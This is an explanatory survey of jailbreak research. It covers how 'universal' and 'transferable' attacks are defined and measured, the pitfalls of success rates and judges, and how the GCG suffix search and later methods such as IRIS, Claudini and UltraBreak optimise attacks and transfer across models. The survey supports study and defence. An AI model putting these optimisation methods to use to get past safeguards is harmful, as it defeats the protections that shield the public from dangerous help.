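# Universal jailbreak prompts and model-specific attacks: how well fixed attacks transfer across frontier chat models

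## What makes a jailbreak universal and how success is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to give harmful help it would refuse if the user asked plainly. Developers train the model to refuse by having people or other models compare its possible answers to dangerous requests, then shifting it towards the preferred ones. Developers of hosted models usually also add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read the request or the output and stop the exchange when it looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a setup for Claude Fable 5. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar layering of model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. A jailbreak has to get past every layer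 that applies, and it is often hard to tell from outside which layer produced a given refusal.

Some jailbreaks are worded for a single question, while others are templates, fixed texts with a slot where the attacker can paste any request. "Universal jailbreak" usually means a template that works for nearly any request, so the attacker doesn't have to invent a new trick each time.

### Requests, models and versions

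A jailbreak can be universal in three ways. It can work across requests, so that one template extracts help with explosives, malware and pathogens. It can work across models, so that a prompt written for one company's system also works on another's. It can also work across versions, so that it still succeeds after an update to the model it was written for. An attack can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a story that gets every model on the market to answer one particular request works across models but not across requests. A template tuned for weeks on one model may work for many requests but fail on other models.

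The same attack can succeed at very different rates on different models. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) optimised text attacks on two open models at a time and tested them on fourteen others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100% across those fourteen.

Versions of the same model also count as different models, but they need separate treatment because providers patch known jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of frontier safeguards by the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do worse than fresh adaptations because of patching. However, providers do not always patch. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reported that a public jailbreak for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model.

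An attack's success rate can also depend on which release of a model is tested. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) ran an automated attack called TAP against the August 2024 release of GPT-4o and succeeded on 34% of one request set, where earlier work had reported 94% on an early release. They attribute the drop to stronger safety tuning, but some of it may come from their unusually strict standard for success.

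### Rate, threshold and transfer

Testers begin with a list of n requests, the request set. They insert each request q into the template T, send the resulting text T(q) to the model m, and collect the answer. A judge J, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then marks the answer 1 if it gives the harmful help and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the mean of those marks:

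ASR(T, m) = (1/n) × [ J(q₁, m(T(q₁))) + … + J(qₙ, m(T(qₙ))) ]

If the judge marks 36 answers out of 50 as harmful, the ASR is 72%.

A template T is universal on model m, for a given request set, if ASR(T, m) reaches the testers' stated threshold. It transfers to another model m′ if the attacker built and selected it without using m′, and ASR(T, m′) also reaches the threshold without any change to the template's wording. Many papers report ASR(T, m′) without setting a threshold, which is fine if they don't describe a rate such as 20% as "universal and transferable".

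Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use a more general notation in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The attacker constructs the attack with a system L₀, requests D₀ and a judge J₀, and the testers measure it with a system L, requests D and a judge J. The attack is direct if L₀ and L are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. It is also useful to distinguish the attacker's requests and judge from the testers'. For example, if the attacker tunes a template on the same fifty requests that the testers later use to score it, the score is weak evidence that the template would work on other requests.

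The choice of test requests matters as much as the threshold. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. The study that introduced the set had reported success rates between 31% and 52%, depending on the model, without any jailbreak. Testing a template on such a list therefore counts answers as jailbreaks even when the model would have given them anyway. Studies should report the success rate for the plain requests alongside the rate for the template.

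### How strict is "universal"?

Huang and colleagues call a jailbreak method universal if it can turn any harmful request into an attack by inserting the request into a template, through a simple procedure that needs no help from a person or an AI. This definition does not depend on how often the attack succeeds, so it includes a template that fails nine times in ten and excludes an attack that a second model must rewrite for every request, however well it works.

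Timm and colleagues instead define a universal jailbreak by its outcomes. A template counts as universal on a given model if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one of five harm domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. This standard is demanding within a domain, but a template can meet it without succeeding in the other four. Luck can also play a small part, since a template with a true success rate of 70% would reach 54 successes about one time in five.

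The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, considers whether a jailbreak works for an attacker's whole project. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a member of the institute, adds that the jailbreak must carry a user through a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model, and must be a "recipe" for consistently getting accurate harmful information. Such a technique need not be a single fixed text. Separately, Davies measures how long the team needs to break a model, and admits that this is a rough metric.

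A template that meets a 75% success bar can still be very unlikely to complete a long process. If a project needs twenty harmful answers and the template succeeds on each with probability 0.75, it gets all twenty about 0.3% of the time. Three tries at each answer raise this to 73% if the failures are random, but retrying doesn't help if the template always fails on the same quarter of the requests.

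Anthropic grades jailbreaks by breadth. A jailbreak is minor if it only lets through requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, narrow if it unlocks one specific harmful behaviour, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. These distinctions mattered in June 2026, when the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 after learning of a bypass, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and non-universal, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic was not a neutral party, but its complaint that the industry had no agreed way to describe the severity of a jailbreak seems right.

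Anthropic has since published a draft severity scale that grades cybersecurity jailbreaks on "universality", how much capability the attacker gains, how easily the technique becomes a working attack, and how easily somebody could discover it. A technique that works on only a single software vulnerability scores zero for universality. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that also includes scope (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

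### A worked example

The table below gives the ASR of three templates on three models. The numbers are invented.

| Template | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| B | 18% | 84% | 78% | 60% |
| C | 72% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| Best template for each model | 90% (A) | 84% (B) | 78% (B) | 84% |

An attacker who knows the target model can use A on X and B on Y and Z, for an average success rate of 84%. An attacker who must use one template for all three models does best with C, which averages 70% even though it is not the best template for any single model. A is the most effective template on X but has the lowest average across the three models.

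The 14-point gap is the average gain in ASR from choosing the best of these templates for each model instead of using one template for all of them. In general, it is the mean over models of the highest ASR on each, minus the highest mean ASR of any single template. It can never be negative, and it is zero only if one template has or ties for the highest ASR on every model. The gain is 18 points on X, 15 on Z, and only 9 on Y.

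Ranking the attacks by a success threshold gives yet another order, and the choice of threshold can determine which attack ranks first. At 75%, B is universal on two models, while A and C are universal on one each. At 60%, C is universal on all three.

In a real version of this table, the bottom row would tend to overstate the fitted attack's success, because the highest of several noisy rates is often high partly by luck. The problem is worse with a thousand templates than with three. Testers can correct for it by choosing the template on one half of the requests and measuring its success rate on the other. However, the row leaves out newly written attacks, and an attacker who writes one for model X might well beat 90%. If somebody chose C by looking at all three columns, its scores are not evidence of transfer, and testers would need to try it on a fourth model that was not used in the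 choice.

### Access and adaptation

The attacks someone can build for a particular model depend on their access to it. White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients, which let the attacker compute how a small change to the input would alter the output. Black-box access means seeing only the model's answers. Models with public weights allow white-box access, and anyone who holds the weights can also run the model without the provider's filters or strip out its safety training. Hosted models like Claude and ChatGPT allow only black-box access. An attacker who wants to use white-box methods against a hosted model has to build the attack on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope that it transfers.

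Attacks also differ in whether they change in response to the target. A fixed attack is complete before the attacker sends it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker queries the target or inspects its internals, then revises the attack over several rounds. Timm and colleagues use this feedback as the dividing criterion, so an attack is still fixed if a language model rewrites the request once without seeing the target's answer, or if the attacker sends the same scripted follow-up whatever the target said.

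An attack can be developed adaptively and then used as a fixed prompt. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a 2023 method, uses white-box access to optimise a string of tokens to append to a request. The finished string is plain text, so anyone can paste it into another model.

Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their first edition because fixed attacks take few enough resources to test across many templates and requests. They also note that fixed attacks tend to plateau against the most robust targets, where adaptive attacks can still make progress. A low attack success rate (ASR) for a set of fixed templates is therefore only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, which could be much higher.

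### How many attempts?

Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt on one try and comply with it on the next. Many studies therefore count a request as a success if any of K tries works. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1%, for which this chance reaches about 60% over 90 tries. Similarly, a template that works 2% of the time on every request passes a 75% threshold if each request gets about 70 tries, though the template itself is unchanged.

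Some published results count an attack as successful if any one of several tries works. Huang and colleagues' attack teaches the model a randomly generated code and puts the request in that code. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it succeeded on 86.3% of a standard set of 320 requests, where success meant that at least one of up to 20 random codes worked. They report that repeated tries more than doubled the single-try success rate on every model they tested.

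Counting an attack as successful if any of several attempts works is reasonable, since a real attacker can try again, but comparisons are misleading when the number of attempts differs. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings beat GCG by 89% to 31%. That method needed only one success among 392 answers per request, while GCG was given one answer. They also sampled plain requests, with no jailbreak, fifty times each at a high randomness setting. Llama 2 7B, an open model known for caution, gave at least one successful answer to 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of seventeen jailbreaks on that model. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the judges differed, but the best jailbreak does not appear to do much better than repeating the plain request.

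Changing the budget can even reverse the ranking of a fixed and an adaptive attack. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an adaptive method, which rephrases the request over several rounds, beat a fixed science-fiction template by 64% to 32%. When they limited both to five candidate answers per request, the template won by 66% to 16%. This change also reduced the number of separate searches the rephrasing method could run, so the answer limit alone may not explain the reversal. Either comparison alone would still make the ranking look firmer than it is. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, states the budget for its chemical and biological misuse results, which give the chance of a break within one attempt.

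### Who decides what counts?

The crudest way to measure success is to search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if none appear. By this measure, Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks which translate the request into a less widely spoken language succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases (50 requests on each of three small open models). They then had a language model grade the answers, giving refusals zero and scoring the rest on how specific and convincing they were. When only scores above the middle of the scale counted as successes, the rate fell to 2.7%. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English.

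Which judge is more lenient depends on the attack. A third judge in the same study, a classifier from earlier work, labeled 62.7% of the translation attacks successful, far more than the language model did. But it labeled none of the answers to the science-fiction template successful, while the language model labeled 37.3% of them that way.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the damage. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures, the measured rate will on average be

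TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If a lenient judge catches 95% of real successes and wrongly passes 30% of failures, an attack that truly works 90% of the time will measure 88.5%, which is close enough, but one that truly works 5% of the time will measure about 33%. The judge distorts results most when real success is rare, as it usually is when a template is used on a model it was not built for, so weak transfer will look moderate.

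Strict judging, by contrast, can understate success. Huang and colleagues had people check every answer that an automated judge had marked unsafe and remove the false positives. They did not add back successes the judge had missed, so the human review could only lower the measured success rates. Timm and colleagues required three automated judges to agree and checked the result against human labels for 600 answers. The judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those error rates applied evenly to every template, a template would need a true success rate of about 98% to measure 75%. The error rates surely vary (the judges missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cyber), so 98% is only a rough guide, but the 75% bar is probably harder to reach than it looks.

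Judge errors are hardest to spot when they differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 76% and 16%. The measured success rates are therefore 60% and 46%, so the attack appears to lose strength when it moves to the second system, although the two are equally vulnerable. Testers can address this by reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack, but Chouldechova and colleagues observe that jailbreak studies rarely do so.

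## Optimised suffixes: what GCG does and where its attacks transfer

People wrote most early jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, an automated method that optimises a string of tokens, called the suffix, and appends it to a request. The paper describes these attacks as universal, meaning that one suffix works on many requests, and transferable, meaning that it also works on other models. For plain GCG, later work has supported universality much better than transfer.

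### How the search works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. GCG uses those probabilities to score a suffix. For each request q, the attacker writes an opening y that agrees to help and repeats the request. If s is the suffix, the loss is

L(s) = −log p(y | q + s)

where p(y | q + s) is the probability that the model begins its answer with y. This is the product of the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The product is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. If a change to the suffix raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43.

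Zou and colleagues optimise the suffix to produce an agreeable opening because a harmful answer can take many forms, and a model that has started by agreeing usually carries on. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, since a suffix could get an agreeable first word by telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless. Even when the target is a full opening, a low loss doesn't guarantee success. As Huang and colleagues point out, a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse, so a judge still has to read the answer.

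Lowering the loss is hard because tokens are discrete. The attacker can replace a token but can't adjust it slightly, and a suffix of twenty tokens allows hundreds of thousands of single replacements. GCG narrows these down with the gradient, which is why it needs white-box access. For each position in the suffix, the gradient estimates how much a different token would change the loss. The estimate is rough, so GCG uses it only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on a random sample of candidates from the shortlist to get their true losses, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this for several hundred rounds.

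An older method called AutoPrompt works almost the same way, except that it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG considers every position in each round. When Zou and colleagues tried to make the open model Vicuna-7B produce exact harmful sentences, GCG succeeded on 88% of them and AutoPrompt on 25%.

To make a suffix universal, GCG adds up the loss over several requests. To help it transfer, GCG also adds up the loss over several surrogate models m:

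total loss = Σₘ Σ_q −log pₘ(y_q | q + s)

Zou and colleagues used 25 requests and up to four surrogates. They added the requests one at a time, each only after the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. Optimising the sum over requests directly favours a suffix that works on many requests, as the attacker wants, at least on the surrogates. Summing over models is less certain to help the attacker, because the commercial model they hope to break is not included.

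A GCG suffix built on Vicuna-7B succeeded on 98% of 100 requests that the search had not used. One built on Llama 2 7B, which had much firmer safety training, succeeded on 84%. Both would meet a 75% threshold for universality on the model they were built on.

The finished suffixes mostly look like gibberish. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) note in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* that existing defences easily detect them, because language models assign such text extremely low probability. An input filter on a hosted system could therefore block a suffix that would have worked on the model itself.

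### The original transfer rates

Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on five commercial models with 388 requests. The table gives the success rates.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Handwritten instruction to agree | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of two suffixes built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
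| One suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

These results are historical, since newer models have long replaced all five. They were remarkable in 2023 because a string of gibberish optimised on a small open model got GPT-3.5 to answer nearly half of the requests, even though the attackers had no access to its weights.

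People usually quote the bottom row, which is the least informative about a fixed attack. In that row, a request counts as broken if any of four suffixes worked (three short ones and a long one that joins them). For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight answers per suffix and counted a success if any was harmful, so the 66% allows up to 32 answers per request. The paper's overview also gives different headline figures from the table, with 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 instead of 86.6% and 46.9%.

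The best suffix depended on the target model, even in the paper that made the case for transfer. Among the rows that test a single text, the only rate above 75% is 79.6%, for the joined suffix on GPT-3.5. That suffix did worse than a shorter one on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. GPT-4 often failed to interpret the long input and returned a request for clarification. Adding Guanaco, another open model, to the surrogates raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and slightly lowered it on GPT-4.

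The attack worked on Claude 2 for only 2.1% of requests, or about eight out of 388. The paper's opening figure shows a harmful answer from Claude 2, but Zou and colleagues got it only after drawing the model into a word game that disguised the key terms. One of them also reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then worked. This is good evidence that a persistent user could break GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show how well a fixed suffix works.

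In the first half of one run, transfer to commercial models improved as the loss on the surrogates fell. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer got worse, probably because the suffix was overfitting to the surrogates. An attacker who keeps the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore miss the one that transfers best, and can't tell when to stop without querying the target.

Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were easier targets because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity*, later linked transfer between two models to how similarly they represent text, which fits this suspicion.

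### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) tested the transfer claim more stringently in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They used three of the original sets of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, Vicuna-7B with Vicuna-13B, and both of those with two sizes of Guanaco. They ran GCG three times on each set and tested the nine resulting suffixes on thirteen open models.

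They also changed how to measure success. The original study had looked for stock phrases in the answers, which Meade and colleagues considered brittle, so they used Llama Guard, an open classifier that labels answers as harmful or harmless. And they reported the gain over no attack instead of the raw success rate:

gain = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR for plain requests)

Without any suffix, Vicuna-7B gave harmful answers to 12% of requests on average across five request sets, and Koala-7B to 20%.

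The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. Since the formula turns negative differences into zeros, a mean of zero implies that no suffix raised the success rate on these models. The test also favoured the suffixes, because Meade and colleagues used the same 25 requests to optimise and test them.

Suffixes from two of the three source sets did have some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the two Vicuna-only sets worked on Guanaco-7B. The resistant models differed from the others mainly in their safety training. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling developers had trained their models on comparisons between answers, a method called preference optimisation. The remaining models had learned to refuse, if at all, by imitating example answers. OpenChat-3.5-7B was a partial exception, as it resisted some suffixes without preference-based safety training.

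Meade and colleagues also ran GCG on the six resistant models, one at a time and in three pairs, to test whether the earlier suffixes had failed on them because they came from models that were easier to attack. They again found no consistent transfer to other models. Suffixes built on Llama2-7B-Chat did not work on Llama2-13B-Chat, or vice versa, though both belong to the same family.

This second experiment is harder to interpret than the first, because many of its suffixes did not work even on the model they were optimised on, and such suffixes can't show much about transfer. On Llama2-13B-Chat the average gain was 4 points. Two of the three suffixes drew no harmful answers from it, so the third must have worked on about three of the 25 requests. Meade and colleagues stopped each search after 24 hours, and a longer or luckier search might have found stronger suffixes. They respond that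 24 hours is already more computing than an average attacker could afford, which is fair for 2024 but leaves out well-funded attackers.

Suffixes transferred much better across requests than across models, so an attack can work on nearly any request to one model and fail on another model. Meade and colleagues tested suffixes built on imitation-trained models on new requests, including hate speech and controversial topics that the search had not covered. The suffixes worked on most of these sets. On four models, the gain was higher for unseen requests from the original set than for the requests used in the search.

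Meade and colleagues made one of those four models by training Llama 2's base version on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2% of plain requests, but GCG broke it within the first few rounds of the search. Llama2-7B-Chat was far more resistant. Training on another model's answers can evidently teach a model to refuse plain requests without making it as resistant to suffixes.

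Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4. They put less weight on these commercial-model results because OpenAI might have patched its models or added filters without announcing it. They claim that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. Most runs fail, and a suffix from one source set doesn't carry over to most other models. The claim is weaker than their title suggests, but the unreliability is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use GCG as a general-purpose jailbreak. All thirteen models date from 2023 and 2024. Anyone can still download and attack them, but they are a poor guide to the safety training of a current frontier model.

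### Plain GCG on later commercial models

In 2024, Huang and colleagues used GCG as one of the baselines for their own attack, which puts requests into a random code. On the 320 test requests from the standard HarmBench set, their GCG suffix succeeded on 0.3% (one request) with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.6% with Claude 3 Opus, 1.9% with Claude 3 Haiku, 6.6% with GPT-4o and 13.1% (42 requests) with GPT-4o-mini. On a second set of 50 requests, GPT-4o-mini answered three and the other four models answered none.

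These figures show that this suffix transferred badly, but they are weak evidence about what GCG could do with a better surrogate. Huang and colleagues built the suffix on Llama Guard 3, a classifier that sorts text into safe and unsafe. It does not answer requests, so it isn't a natural surrogate for a chat model. A suffix that changes a classifier's output might not affect whether a chat model refuses, so the poor transfer was perhaps to be expected.

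Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) later made that comparison in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*. They built GCG suffixes on Llama 3 8B, an ordinary chat model, and tried the best one on 50 new requests. It worked on 20% of them with GPT-3.5, 2% with GPT-4o, 2% with GPT-4o-mini and none with GPT-4. When they tried fifty different suffixes per request and counted a success if any worked, the rate rose to 70% on GPT-3.5 but stayed at 2% on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard therefore can't be the only reason for the poor transfer to these models. Llama 3 may not be the best surrogate either, since GCG struggled to break it in the first place.

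### Better suffixes from the same surrogate

Huang, Shah and colleagues got better results for attackers by reusing suffixes across requests. They ran GCG separately on each of 50 requests, then tried every resulting suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, a suffix worked on the request it was optimised for only 34% of the time, but the best single suffix worked on 88% of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2% and 18%.

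This is odd, because a suffix fitted to one request ought to do best on that request. It could not happen if GCG always found the best possible suffix, so the search must often get stuck on poor ones. Huang, Shah and colleagues restarted it with ten different random seeds and found large differences between runs, and some requests consistently produced better suffixes than others. They estimate that fewer than one suffix in ten is both universal and transferable. Meade and colleagues ran GCG only three times for each source set in their tests on the thirteen open models, so they could easily have missed such a suffix.

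Selection also improved transfer to other open models. The best rate rose from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. However, the attacker in this experiment chose the best suffix separately for each target, using the target's 2,500 answers to all 50 requests with all 50 suffixes, so this isn't transfer in the strict sense. The selection and the scoring also used the same requests, so luck inflates the result somewhat.

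Their second change was to the loss. Earlier researchers had found that models like Llama 3 have an internal signal that is strong when the model is about to refuse. Huang, Shah and colleagues' method, IRIS, penalises that signal, so the search favours suffixes that suppress refusal as well as produce an agreeable opening. IRIS works with different search methods. The team combined it with GCG and with AutoDAN, which automatically improves a jailbreak written by a person. The table shows the results on 50 new requests, with Llama 3 as the surrogate throughout.

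| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| GCG with IRIS | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| AutoDAN with IRIS | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

IRIS helped substantially in every column. With a better loss, a suffix optimised on an 8-billion-parameter model could evidently still transfer to GPT-4o. On HarmBench, whose requests were not used to build the attack, the AutoDAN version succeeded on 73% of requests with GPT-4o-mini and 43% with o1-mini, an early reasoning model. With fifty suffixes to try on each request, those rates rose to 85% and 71%.

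These figures, which readers would naturally compare with GCG's failures, come from the version with a handwritten start. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDAN without IRIS reached 60%, compared with 22% for GCG with IRIS. Most of the transfer to that model seems to come from human-written text, with the new loss adding another 26 points. On GPT-3.5, however, GCG with IRIS nearly matches the best attack. The paper shows that optimisation can improve transfer, but it gives much less support to the idea that pure gibberish suffixes are a practical threat to stronger models.

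It is also unclear whether the best suffix was chosen without using the target model. The formula for choosing it uses the target's answers to the 50 training requests, but the description says the attacker queries the target only once per request. If Huang, Shah and colleagues followed the formula, an attacker who had to choose the suffix using only Llama 3 might do worse. On the other hand, their automated judge missed two to three times as many successes for IRIS as for the older attacks, partly because it struggled with answers in foreign languages. These misses would make the reported rates too low.

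OpenAI has since replaced all the models in the table, as well as o1-mini, so IRIS is evidence about commercial models up to early 2025.

### Do suffixes still transfer?

None of these studies tested a GCG suffix on a frontier chat model from 2026, so the current evidence is mainly the impressions of people who do this work. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* is a September 2026 interview with Matt Fredrikson, who co-authored the GCG paper and now runs the testing company Gray Swan. Its summary mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but names no study, model or success rate. The description fits the 2023 work, in which suffixes optimised on Vicuna also worked on ChatGPT, so it probably refers to that work and not to a new result.

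Gibberish attacks still work but transfer less well than they used to, because AI companies' training methods have grown apart, according to the show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. The notes give no figures, but the claim agrees with the measurements up to GPT-4o and comes from an organisation that regularly tests frontier safeguards, so it deserves more weight than a vague reference to past transfer.

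Optimisation methods have kept improving. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI agents such as Claude Code a library of more than thirty existing attack methods and had them write better ones. The paper reports two main results, both on open models with some form of defence.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages safe or unsafe under a given policy. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing optimiser got 47.5% labelled safe. The best optimisers from two separate agent runs reached 75% and 80%. The agents had developed them using a single request outside those 40. An attacker who gets past this filter would still need the chat model behind it to answer.

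The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta researchers and others had trained to resist prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in material the model should treat as data, such as a web page. The test used 50 harmless tasks, and the attack succeeded if the model dropped the task and printed one fixed word. The best agent-written optimisers succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the strongest older method after automatic tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the two best agents' optimisers reached 92% and 84%.

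The agents wrote these optimisers without using SecAlign, working instead on three small, unrelated models and a different task, so the paper can reasonably call the optimisers transferable. But the suffixes didn't transfer. The researchers ran the optimiser again for each target, with full access to that model's weights. The method is general-purpose, but the attacks it produced are model-specific, and the paper treats the need for gradients as a limit on misuse.

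Given *Claudini*'s result, anyone who publishes a model's weights should assume that attackers can now build better suffixes for it with little human expertise. For a hosted model like Claude or ChatGPT, the result matters only if stronger optimisers also produce suffixes that transfer better, which *Claudini* did not test. They might not, since Zou and colleagues saw transfer get worse late in a search even though the loss on the surrogates had not risen. Still, *Claudini*'s results are much more recent than those for GCG or IRIS, and both of its targets are open models that users can keep running after the developers release new ones.

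### Optimised images

Many chat models also accept images, which are in one way easier to optimise than text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps instead of swapping whole tokens. The attacker then sends the same optimised image with every request. If such images transferred to other models, they would be a convenient universal jailbreak.

Image-based jailbreaks have mostly not transferred between vision-language models. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, looked for transferable ones across some 40 open models without success. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, found the same problem in older methods. One of these, UMK, optimises an image together with a text suffix. It succeeded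 on 97.8% of requests with Qwen2-VL, the model it was built on. On Qwen-VL-Chat, from the same developer, it succeeded on 0.6%, far below the 22.9% of requests that model answered without the attack.

Cui and colleagues designed an attack called UltraBreak to avoid this overfitting. They moved, rotated and resized the image throughout the search so that it could not depend on exact pixels. They also rewarded answers close in meaning to the desired one, whereas earlier attacks optimised for exact words. The resulting image was less effective on Qwen2-VL, at 81.6%, but reached 72.7% on Qwen-VL-Chat. Across five open models not used in the search, it averaged 71% on one request set, compared with 41% for plain requests. On a set of more overtly harmful requests, it averaged 52%, compared with 6% for plain requests.

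Part of this gain comes from the text, because UltraBreak also rewords the request. Cui and colleagues tested the reworded text alone, and on four of the open models it succeeded 41% of the time on average on the first request set. Adding the image raised this to 72%, though on LLaVA, a model with weak safety training, the text did slightly better without it. This result improves on earlier image attacks and challenges the view that an attacker needs several surrogate models to get transfer.

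On three commercial models the gains were much smaller.

| Model | Plain requests | UltraBreak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26% | 39% | +13 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28% | 42% | +14 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6% | 16% | +10 points |

All three are small, cheap models. Cui and colleagues call the attack "highly effective" against them because it succeeded 32% of the time on average, but plain requests already succeeded 20% of the time. Both rates are high partly because Cui and colleagues left out the most harmful requests, for ethical reasons and to avoid having providers block them.

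Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had about 50 requests, so the ten-point gain on Claude 3 Haiku is probably five requests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released far stronger models, and these results don't show how well an optimised image would work on a current frontier model.

Cui and colleagues found that, on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger target. They built their main image on a 7-billion-parameter model. They expect that larger surrogates would let the method work on larger targets, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

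## Experiments on why some attacks transfer and others do not

An attack that breaks one model might fail on another because it exploits a quirk of the surrogate, because the two models process text too differently, or because the second model's developer trained it to resist such attacks. Transfer rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so researchers have tested them on open models, where they can measure how a prompt changes the internal computation and then alter that computation to see if the attack still works. They can't do this with a hosted model like Claude, so most of the experiments below use open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters.

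### How a suffix dominates the end of the prompt

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) asked why some GCG suffixes work on many requests and others on hardly any. They built 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimising each for a single request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on at least 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

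The explanation depends on the template that chat software wraps around the user's message. A few template tokens always come between the message and the answer. The model turns every token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates that vector layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the vector of the last template token, so the information attention adds to that vector can determine whether the answer begins with a refusal.

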